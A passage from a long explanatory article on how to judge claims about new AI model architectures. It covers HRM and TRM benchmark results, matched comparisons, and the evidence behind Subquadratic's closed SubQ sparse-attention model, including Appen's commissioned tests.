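HRM's training data for ARC-AGI-1 came from 960 tasks: 400 from the public training set, 160 from a similar collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which Wang and colleagues reported their score. When ARC Prize trained only on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs, HRM still scored 31%.

Training on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks is legitimate, because every ARC task supplies them for the solver to study. It would be leakage if the model had also been given the correct output for the test grid, which HRM was not. HRM learns from the demonstrations by adjusting its parameters, whereas a language model receives them in its prompt and answers with its parameters fixed. Earlier competitors had also used this kind of test-time training. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winners of the 2024 competition, who scored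 53.5%, were among the teams whose models adapted at test time.

When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the test grid and an identification code for the puzzle, but not the demonstration pairs. It learned during training which transformation goes with which code. The trained model has no code for a new task, so it can't attempt one without further training. A score of 41% therefore measures how well the whole procedure learns each task's rule from a few examples and their altered copies. It is weak evidence that the model acquired general reasoning skills from 1,000 tasks and applied them to new ones.

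Even the 31% may include some transfer between evaluation tasks, since the model trained on all 400 together. A stricter experiment would train a separate model for each task. ARC Prize did not have time to run it but guessed that the score would be about 21%, the result of CompressARC, an earlier system by Liao and Gu that works this way. CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters (ARC Prize, 2025).

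The altered copies also mattered. Wang and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each task by rotating, flipping and recolouring the grids. ARC Prize found that 300 versions worked nearly as well, and that using 30 lowered the score by only about 4 points.

### Large gains from the same design

Independent researchers soon repeated the main finding on Sudoku. Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed the high-level module and doubled the low-level one to eight layers, which made the model equivalent to a plain transformer inside the outer loop. This model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In the original paper, a transformer of this size had solved none of the puzzles.

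Ren and Liu left HRM's architecture alone and still raised its Sudoku score enormously. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, noticed that HRM could solve very hard puzzles and yet fail on one with a single empty cell. They blamed the training data, which contained only hard puzzles, so the model had little practice at recognising a nearly finished grid and leaving it alone. Adding easier versions of the same puzzles removed the failures. They also had the model attempt each puzzle several times with the digits relabelled, ran ten saved versions of the model from different points in training, and took a vote:

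| Version of HRM | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| Original | 54.5% |
| With easier puzzles in training | 59.9% |
| With relabelled attempts | 73.2% |
| With several saved versions | 64.7% |
| With all three | 96.9% |

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is closer to guessing than to reasoning. On many puzzles, its error stayed flat for several passes and then dropped to zero at once, and sometimes the model settled on a wrong answer. Their description fits these results, but sudden success does not prove guessing, and the study covers only Sudoku. The 42-point gain matters more here. The only change to training added about 5 points by itself, and most of the rest required many more attempts per puzzle.

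The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC competition, did change the architecture. Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two networks with one network of two layers, which alternately updates a draft answer and a set of working notes. With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7.8% on those of ARC-AGI-2. A version for Sudoku scored 87.4%, and its ablations give a good idea of where that came from:

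| Version | Sudoku-Extreme |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Two networks instead of one | 82.4% |
| No averaging of the parameters over training | 79.9% |
| Four layers, repeated fewer times | 79.5% |
| Attention instead of a simpler mixing layer | 74.7% |
| Fewer repetitions within each pass | 73.7% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The shortcut in the second-last row saves memory by tracing each error back through only the last run of each module. With it, TRM was hardly better than HRM. Tracing errors through a full cycle instead raised TRM's score by 31 points without changing the network's layers.

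The drops in the table add up to about 78 points, although TRM leads HRM by only 32. The components depend on each other, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the score comes from the architecture. For example, ARC Prize concluded that the repetition inside each pass helped HRM little, but in TRM, which has better training, cutting the repetition lowered the score by 14 points.

The effect of an architecture also depends on the task. The mixing layer that helped so much with Sudoku scored 0% on mazes, where attention scored 85.3%, and it also did much worse than attention on both ARC tests. If the paper had included only the Sudoku results, readers might have concluded that attention hurts performance.

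During the analysis, HRM's developers explained the identification codes to ARC Prize. They said earlier versions of HRM had read the demonstration pairs directly, which worked well on larger collections of similar puzzles but much worse on the small ARC data set. That is a reasonable engineering explanation, but it does not address the finding about the two modules.

Sapient Intelligence (2026) has since applied the design to language with HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters announced in May 2026. The company said the model needed a thousandth of the training tokens that leading models use. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the page that accompanies the download, describes the training data as structured public datasets, so HRM-Text differs from leading models in its data as well as its architecture. A transformer trained on the same datasets would be a better baseline. It should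 also get the same amount of computation, because a model that repeats its layers does more work on every token.

### What to hold equal

Two systems can match in one resource and differ widely in another, and the choice of which resource to match favours different kinds of design. Matching parameter counts favours models that use the same parameters repeatedly, such as HRM, and disadvantages models that store many parameters but activate only a few for each token. This is the right comparison when memory is scarce, as on a phone.

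Giving both systems the same training data favours designs that do more calculation per example and systems already trained on other data. For example, the company behind SubQ started from an existing model's parameters, so its system also inherited what that model had learned. Matching training computation instead favours designs that need less computation per example, because they can train on more examples. The comparison also depends on how computation is measured. Counting arithmetic operations ignores how well a design runs on real hardware, while counting hours favours established designs because engineers have spent years speeding up their code.

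Inference compute, the compute needed to run the finished model, depends on the length of the text. A state space model may need at least as much as a transformer for a short email but far less for a long book. Comparing models at equal inference compute also favours small models that trained for a long time, because the comparison leaves out training compute.

Tuning effort is the hardest resource to match. Giving both architectures the same number of tuning trials favours the transformer, because its default settings already reflect years of tuning by other people. If tuning is unlimited, the developer's own system usually has the advantage.

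A made-up example shows how the winner can change. A looped model has 100 million parameters and runs all its layers four times for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token each time the layers run, and generating text takes two. The plain transformers run their layers once:

| System | Parameters | Training tokens | Training operations | Operations per generated token | Score |
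|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped model | 100 million | 10 billion | 24 × 10¹⁸ | 800 million | 66% |
| Plain transformer A | 100 million | 10 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million | 60% |
| Plain transformer B | 100 million | 40 billion | 24 × 10¹⁸ | 200 million | 67% |
| Plain transformer C | 400 million | 10 billion | 24 × 10¹⁸ | 800 million | 70% |

The looped model beats transformer A by 6 points when both have the same number of parameters and the same training data. It loses to transformer B by 1 point when parameters and training computation are equal, and B needs only a quarter of the computation to run. It loses to transformer C by 4 points when data, training computation and the computation needed to run the model are equal, though C needs four times the memory. A developer could truthfully claim in a press release that the looped model beats a transformer of the same size trained on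 the same data. The looped model is probably the better choice for a hospital with little data and a small device, but not for most other buyers.

The Sudoku results have the same problem. Ren and Liu's HRM-based system scores 96.9%, higher than TRM's 87.4%, but it makes many attempts at each puzzle and TRM makes one. The scores show that HRM can reach high accuracy, but they are weak evidence of which design would score higher given the same number of attempts.

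### A matched pipeline that readers can check

A recent study of graph neural networks is a good template for this kind of experiment. These networks work on points and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule, and update each point's description using messages from its neighbours. A sheaf neural network, a newer variety, also learns a small matrix for each end of a link and uses these matrices to transform the messages.

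Fiorini, Coppola and Liò (2026), in *Benchmarking Sheaf Neural Networks for Inductive Tasks*, took a training pipeline that other researchers had developed for ordinary graph networks and replaced only the message-passing layer. Combining 18 sheaf designs, 14 datasets and eight versions of the pipeline gave 2,016 configurations. Of these, 108 were duplicates and 18 exceeded the parameter limit, so they ran the remaining 1,890.

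The recipe explained 26.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice among the 18 designs explained 21.1%. These shares depend on the options tested, which included a recipe with every optional component removed. The recipe also changed which of two message-passing methods, diffusion or attention, scored higher. On a rank-based scale from 0 to 1, diffusion led by 0.56 to 0.52 with the full recipe, but attention led by 0.35 to 0.14 with all the optional components removed. If one paper had used only the full recipe and another only the stripped-down one, they would have reached opposite conclusions about which method was better.

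The final comparison was less strict because Fiorini and colleagues trained the best sheaf designs five times each but took the scores of rival networks from an earlier paper that had used the same pipeline. No sheaf network beat the best rival on any dataset.

The inherited pipeline may also have put the sheaf networks at a disadvantage. On one dataset, a standard step that rescales signals during training held their accuracy on new examples to at most 11%, while ordinary networks scored over 80%. Removing the step fixed the problem, but the researchers kept it in the comparison so that every system had the same settings. Identical settings are easy to defend and check, but they can be unfair to a design that needs different ones. The researchers reported results both with and without the step, so readers can judge for themselves.

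### Long Range Arena and the effect of pretraining

A larger error of this kind occurred in research on long-sequence models. *Long Range Arena*, which Tay, Dehghani and colleagues released in 2020, consists of six tasks with inputs of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. The tasks include evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying reviews character by character, and deciding whether a line connects two dots in an image given pixel by pixel.

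The designers wanted to compare architectures on equal terms, so they excluded pretraining. Every model started from random parameters and learned only from the labelled examples for each task. In 2021 a state space model called S4 averaged over 80% on the suite, while the best transformers stayed below 60%. It also solved the longest version of the line task, where every earlier model had done no better than chance. Many researchers took these results as strong evidence that state space models were better at connecting distant parts of a sequence.

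Amos, Berant and Gupta tested that conclusion in *Never Train from Scratch* (2023). Before training a model on a task's labels, they trained it to fill in hidden parts of the same task's inputs, using no additional data. An ordinary transformer pretrained this way matched S4's published results on the suite. S4 also improved, but by less, and the gap became very small. They concluded that starting from random parameters had led to a "gross overestimation" of the differences between architectures.

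S4 probably had the advantage because its designers chose starting parameters that let it remember earlier inputs from the beginning. A transformer has to learn from the data which parts of a sequence belong together, and a few thousand labels are often too few for that. S4's advantage was therefore real for anyone training from scratch, but it was a poor guide to language models, which always go through pretraining. *Long Range Arena* tested all models under the same conditions, but leaving out pretraining favoured S4 because it depended on pretraining the least.

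Pretraining takes extra computation, so Amos and colleagues did not show that the transformer was as efficient as S4. S4 also still needed less computation on very long inputs.

### Transformers, state space models and hybrids at larger scale

Later comparisons used pretrained language models and kept the data and most of the training recipe the same. Many included linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, as a state space model does. A hybrid combines layers of this kind with full attention layers.

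*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) set the pattern for these comparisons. Researchers at NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Mamba-2, a descendant of S4, matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when it had to copy something from its input, such as a number from a long phone book. A hybrid that used full attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

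*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covers more designs at smaller sizes. Its 72 models have either 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and span six kinds of linear attention and five ratios of linear to full-attention layers. The ratio had little effect on how well the models predicted text, but they recalled details from the input markedly better with more full attention, especially when there were fewer than three linear layers for each full one. The kinds of linear attention that worked best alone were not always the best in a hybrid, so results for a pure design may not carry over to the hybrids that companies build.

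Two Chinese companies made opposite decisions about hybrid attention in October 2025. Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* describes a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The hybrid beat a full-attention model trained with the same recipe, and it generated text up to six times faster on million-token inputs. MiniMax, which had released large hybrids earlier in the year, went back to full attention for its M2 model. Its engineers said the hybrids had looked just as good on the usual benchmarks but turned out to be clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning.

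These results don't necessarily conflict, because MiniMax had used an older kind of linear attention, with seven linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Each company also ran its own comparisons, and Moonshot had more reason than an outsider would to spend time on its new design.

The evidence from 2026 mostly favours hybrids. The Allen Institute for AI built Olmo Hybrid with 7 billion parameters and largely the same recipe as its transformer Olmo 3. It reported that the hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with about half the training tokens. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) put a hybrid inside TRM, a much smaller model, and kept the number of parameters almost the same. The score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 43.9% to 45.9%. That gain is about eight tasks out of 400 and may be chance, but the result suggests that TRM's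 loop works with other kinds of layer.

Together, these comparisons suggest that a model with a small share of full attention can match or slightly beat a transformer trained on the same data, while using fewer computing resources on long inputs. Models with no full attention still tend to have trouble recalling exact details. The differences in accuracy are usually a few points, far smaller than those *Long Range Arena* once seemed to show.

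### Can small tests predict large results?

Few developers can afford to train two models with billions of parameters just to compare them. Many instead train tiny models on synthetic tasks that each isolate one ability. In an associative recall task, for example, the model reads a list of letters paired with numbers and must then supply the number that goes with a given letter.

Some of these tests predict the performance of larger models fairly well. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli et al., 2024) compared scores on a set of small synthetic tasks with results from more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Designs that did better on the tasks generally predicted text better at larger sizes. Pure state space models also do poorly on the phone book task, as one would expect from recall tests on tiny models, since a summary of fixed size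 can hold only a limited number of pairs.

Another argument for small tests is that their results are less noisy. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu points out that when researchers train models with about 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common size for academic work, random variation can hide the differences between architectures. With an artificial task, researchers can repeat the test many times and make it harder until one design fails. Random variation is a fair objection to studies that rank architectures by a point or two at that size, including parts of the 72-model comparison.

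But a synthetic test can leave out whatever makes the real task hard. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) found that some attention-free models that had solved the existing recall tests perfectly still predicted ordinary text worse than transformers did. Places where the model had to recall something from earlier in the text accounted for 82% of the gap. A transformer with 70 million parameters recalled such information better than an attention-free model with 1.4 billion. The old tests required only one recall, at the end of the list, whereas real text requires many at unpredictable points. The researchers built a test with that property, and it separated the designs in the same way as real text.

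Rankings can also change with model size alone. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay and colleagues trained ten kinds of model at a range of sizes and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. Similarly, MiniMax's small hybrids had matched full attention on the benchmarks it was using. MiniMax later developed tests that exposed the weakness in smaller models, but its engineers could not be sure those tests would still be good predictors at the next size up.

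Small tests seem most reliable for finding out what a design cannot do. If a tiny model with a fixed-size summary fails to recall 50 pairs, a larger one will probably fail at some larger number. Success is weaker evidence, because the large model will also face problems that the test left out. Whether the success of HRM and TRM would carry over to larger models is still largely open, because a design that does best when data is scarce may have no advantage when there is plenty. Both learned from about 1,000 examples per benchmark, and adding layers to TRM lowered its Sudoku score, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to having too little data.

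## What outside testing of a closed model can show

Outsiders could replace parts of HRM and measure the difference because its developers had published the code. Subquadratic, a start-up in Miami, has released neither the code nor the parameters of its language model SubQ, so nobody outside the company can test its new component this way. Outside tests can still support some of the company's claims, but not all.

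### Dense and sparse attention

To compute attention, a model turns each token into several lists of numbers, including a query and a key. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the second token influences the first. Ordinary attention, called dense attention, compares each query with the keys of all earlier tokens, so a text of one million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons in every layer.

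Most of these comparisons contribute almost nothing to the result, so sparse attention calculates only some of them. Early versions followed a fixed pattern, such as the latest few thousand tokens, and missed anything outside it. Newer versions select tokens by content, but the selection itself takes computation.

Suppose a model attends to 8,000 selected tokens for each token it reads. At one million tokens, that makes 8 billion comparisons. If the model finds the 8,000 with a quick check of every earlier key, and a quick check costs a twentieth of a full comparison, the selection adds the equivalent of 25 billion more. A cleverer search might cost only another 8,000 comparisons per token, whatever the length of the text:

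| | 1 million tokens | 4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | 500 billion | 8,000 billion |
| Sparse, with a quick check of every key | 33 billion (15 times less) | 432 billion (19 times less) |
| Sparse, with a search of fixed cost per token | 16 billion (31 times less) | 64 billion (125 times less) |

The saving from the quick check stays below 20 times however long the text is, while the saving from the fixed-compute search keeps growing. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems that check every key spend 60–90% of the time in these layers on selection when the text is near one million tokens. Subquadratic says that its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), avoids this problem because the compute for both selection and attention grows only in proportion to length.

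### The launch in May 2026

Subquadratic announced SubQ on 5 May 2026, along with $29 million in seed funding. It gave the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, as 12 million tokens. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* (2026) claimed that SSA processed a million tokens of input 56.2 times as fast as dense attention. It also gave scores on two retrieval tests and one coding test, and promised more general results later.

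The post has several errors. One table gives a speed-up of 56.2 times at a million tokens, and another gives 52.2. The text puts SubQ "over 8 points" ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on a retrieval test called MRCR, with 42% fewer errors, but the listed scores of 86.2% and 78.3% give a lead of 7.9 points and 36% fewer errors. LLMReference's *SubQ 1M-Preview*, a model catalogue entry, lists a launch score of 65.9% on MRCR, though this and the post's 86.2% may belong to different versions of the model. These discrepancies don't show that SSA doesn't work, but published figures are most of the evidence readers have about a closed model.

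The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quoted an AI engineer who called SubQ "either the biggest breakthrough since the Transformer … or it's AI Theranos", a reference to the blood-testing company whose technology did not work. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that Subquadratic might have built something useful, but that the public evidence did not show it had solved quadratic attention.

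SubQ also turned out to be less new than the launch suggested. In June, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues described the second version in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*. They had started with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and replaced its dense attention with SSA. They did not name the original model, which could read 262,000 tokens, but they extended that limit in stages to two million. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) puts the further training on long texts at roughly a trillion tokens. Starting from someone else's model is common and sensible, but SubQ may have inherited much of its knowledge and coding ability from that model.

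### What Appen tested

Subquadratic hired Appen, a company that sells training data and evaluations, to check its claims. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026), published on 11 May, reports the results. For the benchmarks, Appen could only send text to the model through an API, an interface for other programs, and read its output. Appen had more access for the speed test, where it reviewed the key parts of the algorithm's code and ran SSA side by side with FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for dense attention.

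| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 381 milliseconds, against 21.4 seconds for FlashAttention-2, at 1 million tokens | SSA calculates attention much faster on long texts | the speed of the whole model |
| 95.6% on RULER at 128,000 tokens | the model usually finds facts in a long text | whether dense attention would find more |
| 86.2% on MRCR at up to 1 million tokens | the model can usually tell similar passages apart | performance on longer texts |
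| 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified | the model can fix real software bugs | how much of this ability came from the original model |

The speed test is the strongest evidence for SSA itself. When the text became eight times as long, SSA took about eight times as long and FlashAttention-2 took about 67 times as long. But Appen timed only the attention calculation, and a complete model does a lot of other work on each token that SSA does not speed up. If attention takes 90% of a dense model's running time, making it 56 times faster makes the whole model only 8.6 times faster. Attention's share of the running time rises with the length of the text, so the overall gain does too.

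RULER is a suite of 13 tasks from NVIDIA. In the simplest tasks, the model must find one fact, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text. In others, it must follow a chain of variables or find the most common words. Appen ran each task 100 times, and SubQ answered all the single-needle questions correctly. In the multi-key tasks, where the text contains several similar facts under different keys, its score fell from 96% with two keys to 83% with four and 68% with eight.

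The 68% is probably the most informative of the RULER scores. Sparse attention has to select the right tokens before it can use them, and selection is hardest when many candidates look alike. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh say the drop is expected for all architectures. Other models do lose accuracy on such tasks, but measuring how much of the loss comes from SSA would require running the original model, with its dense attention, on the same questions.

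The weakness may have since disappeared. Ramirez and colleagues reported that SubQ 1.1 Small averaged 99.12% on the 13 tasks at the same length, which is possible only if it scored at least about 88% on every task. Subquadratic says that Appen verified its June results, but Appen's own summary, *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026), gives scores for single-needle tests and a coding test, and no RULER average.

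MRCR is a harder retrieval test. Appen used its most difficult setting, with eight items to keep apart and inputs of 524,288 to 1,048,576 tokens. SubQ's answers tended to be either completely right or completely wrong. In its launch post, Subquadratic compared SubQ's score of 86.2% with scores for five rival models, which ranged from 26.3% to 78.3%. Appen reported results only for SubQ, so its work does not verify SubQ's lead.

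In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh took the 81.8% score as a sign that sparse attention does not reduce quality on complex tasks, but it can't show this without the original model's score for comparison. If the original model scored 86%, the conversion lowered the score by about four points, whereas if it scored 75%, the further training raised it by about seven. Ramirez and colleagues found that some earlier versions of their model got better at retrieval but worse at tests of knowledge, so such losses do happen. Models with ordinary context windows also score about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so it is a poor test of SubQ's main selling point. In June, Appen itself described the benchmark as easier to game than LiveCodeBench, the coding test it was using by then.

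### Was FlashAttention-2 the right baseline?

FlashAttention computes the same results as ordinary dense attention but splits the calculation into blocks that fit in a GPU's fastest memory. The number of operations still grows with the square of the input's length. How fast a given version runs depends heavily on the chip.

Appen used NVIDIA's B200, and by May 2026 there was a better attention program for that chip, FlashAttention-4. *AVO* (2026), a March paper on using AI agents to improve GPU code, names it as the state of the art on the B200's generation of chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why a new version was necessary. The B200 multiplies matrices twice as fast as its predecessor, but other parts of the chip improved less, so attention programs now spend much of their time calculating exponentials and moving data. FlashAttention-4 reorganises the work around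 those bottlenecks. It has become the standard comparison for newer programs. In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) reported an average gain of 7.3% over it.

Subquadratic considered FlashAttention-3 but said it was no faster than FlashAttention-2 on the B200. That is plausible because FlashAttention-3 was designed for the previous generation of chips. It does not justify leaving out FlashAttention-4. In June the company also timed a single attention layer on an H100, a chip from that previous generation, and reported 966 milliseconds for SSA and 54,164 for FlashAttention-2. FlashAttention-3 is typically 1.5 to 2 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the H100, so it would have been the better baseline.

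Appen's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a faster baseline would reduce SSA's speedup. Appen counts 9,095 trillion operations for dense attention on a million tokens. FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, which is 425 trillion operations a second, or about 19% of the B200's peak of 2,250 trillion. A dense program running at 70% of the peak would take 5.8 seconds, and SSA would then be 15 times as fast instead of 56. Even at the full peak, a dense program would take about 4 seconds, more than ten times as long as SSA.

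SSA's program isn't close to the chip's limit either. It did 145 trillion operations in 381 milliseconds, about 17% of the peak rate, so better engineering could speed it up too. If both programs used the chip equally well, the speed-up would be close to the ratio of their operation counts, which Appen put at 62.8. But for someone choosing between the programs available in May, SSA's advantage was probably much smaller than 56 times. It would still have been large, and it would have grown with longer texts.

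### From 12 million tokens to four million

There is much less evidence for the 12-million-token window. Appen's longest inputs in May were about a million tokens. In June, it tested the model on 50 texts of about 12 million tokens, each with a single needle, and the model found 49 of the needles. With so few texts, the true success rate could be as low as 89%. Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani attribute the results at 6 and 12 million tokens to a "nano" variant, but the technical report presents them as results for SubQ 1.1 Small.

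Finding a single needle is also the easiest kind of retrieval. The May model scored 100% on it at 128,000 tokens, but 68% with eight keys at the same length. The June test is good evidence that the method runs on 12 million tokens and can find an isolated fact in them, but weak evidence that it can reason across a whole code base or contract archive, which Subquadratic says its customers need. At 12 million tokens, the model attends to 0.13% of token pairs, a reduction of about 770 times, which the company rounds up to "nearly 1,000x".

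On 2 December 2026 the company released SubQ Savant to the public with a window of four million tokens, so customers can't use it to check the claim about 12 million. Whedon, by then the chief executive, said in Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (2026) that he wanted customers to get used to four million before the company expanded further.

The three models are hard to compare because the headline tests changed with each release:

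| | May preview | SubQ 1.1 Small, June | SubQ Savant, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 13 tasks | 95.6% at 128,000 tokens | 99.12% at 128,000 tokens | 92.6% at 4 million tokens |
| Other long-text tests | MRCR 86.2% | single needle 98% at 12 million tokens | AA-LCR 84.5%, LongBench v2 68% |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified 81.8% | LiveCodeBench 89.7% | DeepSWE 66.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | – | 85.4% | 92.4% |
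| Finance tasks | – | AutomationBench 13% | Fin-RATE 52.2% |

Some of these changes are reasonable, since older tests become too easy and RULER at four million tokens is far more relevant to Savant than RULER at 128,000. The scoring rules differ too. For the 89.7% score on LiveCodeBench, a problem counts as solved if any of four attempts works.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports higher scores for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 than for SubQ Savant on coding, finance and science. It gives no rival scores for RULER at four million tokens or for LongBench v2, the tests with the longest inputs. Few rivals accept four million tokens, but many LongBench v2 texts are short enough for other models to process.

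The announcement also reports that the complete Savant model takes 10.28 seconds to produce its first token when given a million tokens and 45 seconds when given four million. These times are not comparable with the 381 milliseconds, which cover only the attention calculation in an earlier version. They suggest that the whole model's running time grows almost in proportion to input length, as the company claims.

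Old results can easily be credited to a new model. 商傳媒's *美國 AI 新創推 Savant 模型 支援 400 萬 Token 超長上下文* (2026), a Taiwanese news report published the day after the release, credited Savant with the 56-fold speed-up and the 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified, but Appen had measured both on a different model in May.

### Degrees of independence

People often describe a result as either independent or not, but there are several degrees, and each can catch different problems:

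| Kind of evidence | What it can catch | SubQ's results of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported | contradictions in the developer's own figures | most launch figures in May and June, all of Savant's scores |
| Commissioned | invented scores and many errors of measurement | Appen's tests in May and June |
| Run by an outsider through a public interface | weaknesses on tasks the developer would not have chosen | possible since 2 December |
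| Reproduced from released weights or code | wrong explanations of why the system scores well | not possible |

An honest commissioned tester can still run an unhelpful comparison. Appen's timings may be accurate, but they only compare SSA with FlashAttention-2. The validation that VERSES commissioned for AXIOM had a similar limit, because the consultants reran the company's own games. But a commission can also give a tester access that no customer gets. Appen saw code that Subquadratic has not published, and its speed test is still the best outside evidence about SSA.

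Since the public release, outsiders no longer need the company's permission or much money to test the model. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists a price of $0.10 per million input tokens. Running all 13 RULER tasks 100 times each at four million tokens would take 5.2 billion tokens, or about $520 plus a small charge for the answers. Repeating only the multi-key tasks, where the May model was weakest, would cost about $120.

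Savant was released less than a week ago, and there appear to be no independent results for it yet. Artificial Analysis has, however, tested three versions of Snap, Subquadratic's decision model, which scored 68, 73 and 77 on its Decision Index. This shows that Subquadratic can build a competitive product, but the index tests short decisions, so the scores are very little evidence of how well a model can read four million tokens.

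Standard indexes may not help much with Savant either. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed AA-LCR, its test of reasoning across long documents, from its main Intelligence Index. AA-LCR is the only long-text test on which Savant's announcement compares it with rivals. Savant's ranking in the current index would mostly reflect coding, science and office work. Someone will need to test Savant specifically on very long inputs to check its main claim.

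Some questions will stay open even then, because an outsider using an API sees only text and timings. The provider could change the model without notice, or add a search step that picks out relevant passages before the model reads them, and the answers might look the same. Response times depend on how many chips the provider assigns to a request. Prices may not reflect costs, because a start-up may sell below cost to attract customers. These unknowns may not matter to a customer who gets good answers, but they do matter to a researcher who wants to know whether SSA works.

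### Zyphra's published method

Zyphra, another AI company, took a different approach in October 2026, when Lufkin and colleagues published the full design of Zyphra Hierarchical Attention (ZHA). ZHA also aims to make the computation needed for selection grow more slowly than the square of the input length.

ZHA divides the keys into small groups and summarises each group, then summarises groups of summaries, and so on up to six levels. With four items in each group, a summary at the top level covers 4⁶ = 4,096 tokens, so a text of a million tokens has about 250 groups at that level. The search for relevant tokens starts there. It keeps the smallest set of groups that together hold a chosen share of the estimated attention, such as 95%, and discards the rest without searching within them. It repeats this at each lower level until it reaches individual tokens, and the model calculates exact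 attention over the ones that remain.

This works only if a summary can predict how much attention its group deserves. For a query *q* and a group of keys *k*ⱼ, each a list of *d* numbers, the group's total weight is

Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

Calculating the total exactly would require comparing *q* with every key, so Lufkin and colleagues instead train a small set of reference queries. For each reference query, ZHA precomputes a linear approximation to the logarithm of the group's weight that is exact at that query. When a real query arrives, ZHA uses the highest of these approximations as its estimate.

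The researchers measured accuracy by adding ZHA to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and running the original and converted models on the same tests. This comparison is missing for SubQ. They left all the original parameters unchanged and used a billion tokens to train the reference queries. The two models' scores on mathematics, science and coding differed by no more than the noise. On RULER, the six-level version scored 93.3% and the original 96.0%, although ZHA attended to only 1–6% of the tokens. The researchers also reported that Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which has no explicit information about the positions of tokens, lost more accuracy on RULER when converted.

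The speed figures, by contrast, are projections. The researchers did not release an optimised program for ZHA. They used a roofline model, which estimates the running time of each step from the number of operations, the amount of data moved and the speed of the chip. By this estimate, ZHA would overtake MiniMax Sparse Attention, a method that still checks every part of the text, at around 500,000 tokens. The projection assumes that the search keeps 75% of the estimated attention at each level, while the main accuracy results are for 95%. Keeping less makes the search faster but less accurate, so the projected crossover is not for the setting that gave the best accuracy. The suggestion that ZHA could handle hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens is far beyond what the researchers tested.

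The evidence for SubQ and ZHA is therefore strong in different areas. Appen measured SSA's speed, but outsiders can't see how SSA works or how much the conversion reduced accuracy. Zyphra explained its method and measured the loss in accuracy, but nobody has shown that ZHA runs as fast as predicted. Zyphra's results are also self-reported, but anyone with enough GPUs can download Qwen3.6, rebuild ZHA from the paper and check them.

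Lufkin and colleagues also argue that a method which uses the same amount of information at every length will eventually miss something important. They measured how many tokens account for a given share of a model's attention in long novels, and found that the number grew with the length of the text, though more slowly than the text itself. Subquadratic says that Savant's computation per token is the same at any length, so Savant seems to use such a method. Its score of 92.6% on RULER at four million tokens suggests that the loss is still modest at that length, at least on RULER's artificial tasks, but the score is the company's own.

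Other published work makes SubQ's efficiency more believable. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) describes a method that groups similar keys into clusters and searches the clusters. On one attention layer of Qwen-3.8-27B, it processed ten million input tokens 72.4 times as fast as full attention, with similar accuracy across a range of tasks. Such large savings are evidently possible, but this doesn't confirm how SSA achieves them.

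### The case for secrecy

Subquadratic has an understandable reason to keep SSA secret. The company is small, and if it published the method, competitors with far more money and computing power could probably copy it quickly and train larger models with it. Whedon told The Next Web that the way the model picks tokens by content is "kind of where the secret sauce is", and the technical report puts the mechanism "outside the scope of this report".

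This justifies withholding the code, but it is a weaker reason for withholding the name of the original model. Naming the original would not reveal how SSA selects tokens, but it would let anyone run that model on SWE-bench Verified and on RULER's multi-key tasks and see roughly what the conversion and further training changed. If even the name is too sensitive, Subquadratic could give Appen both models and have it publish their scores side by side without identifying the original.

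## Combining results on many tasks into one score

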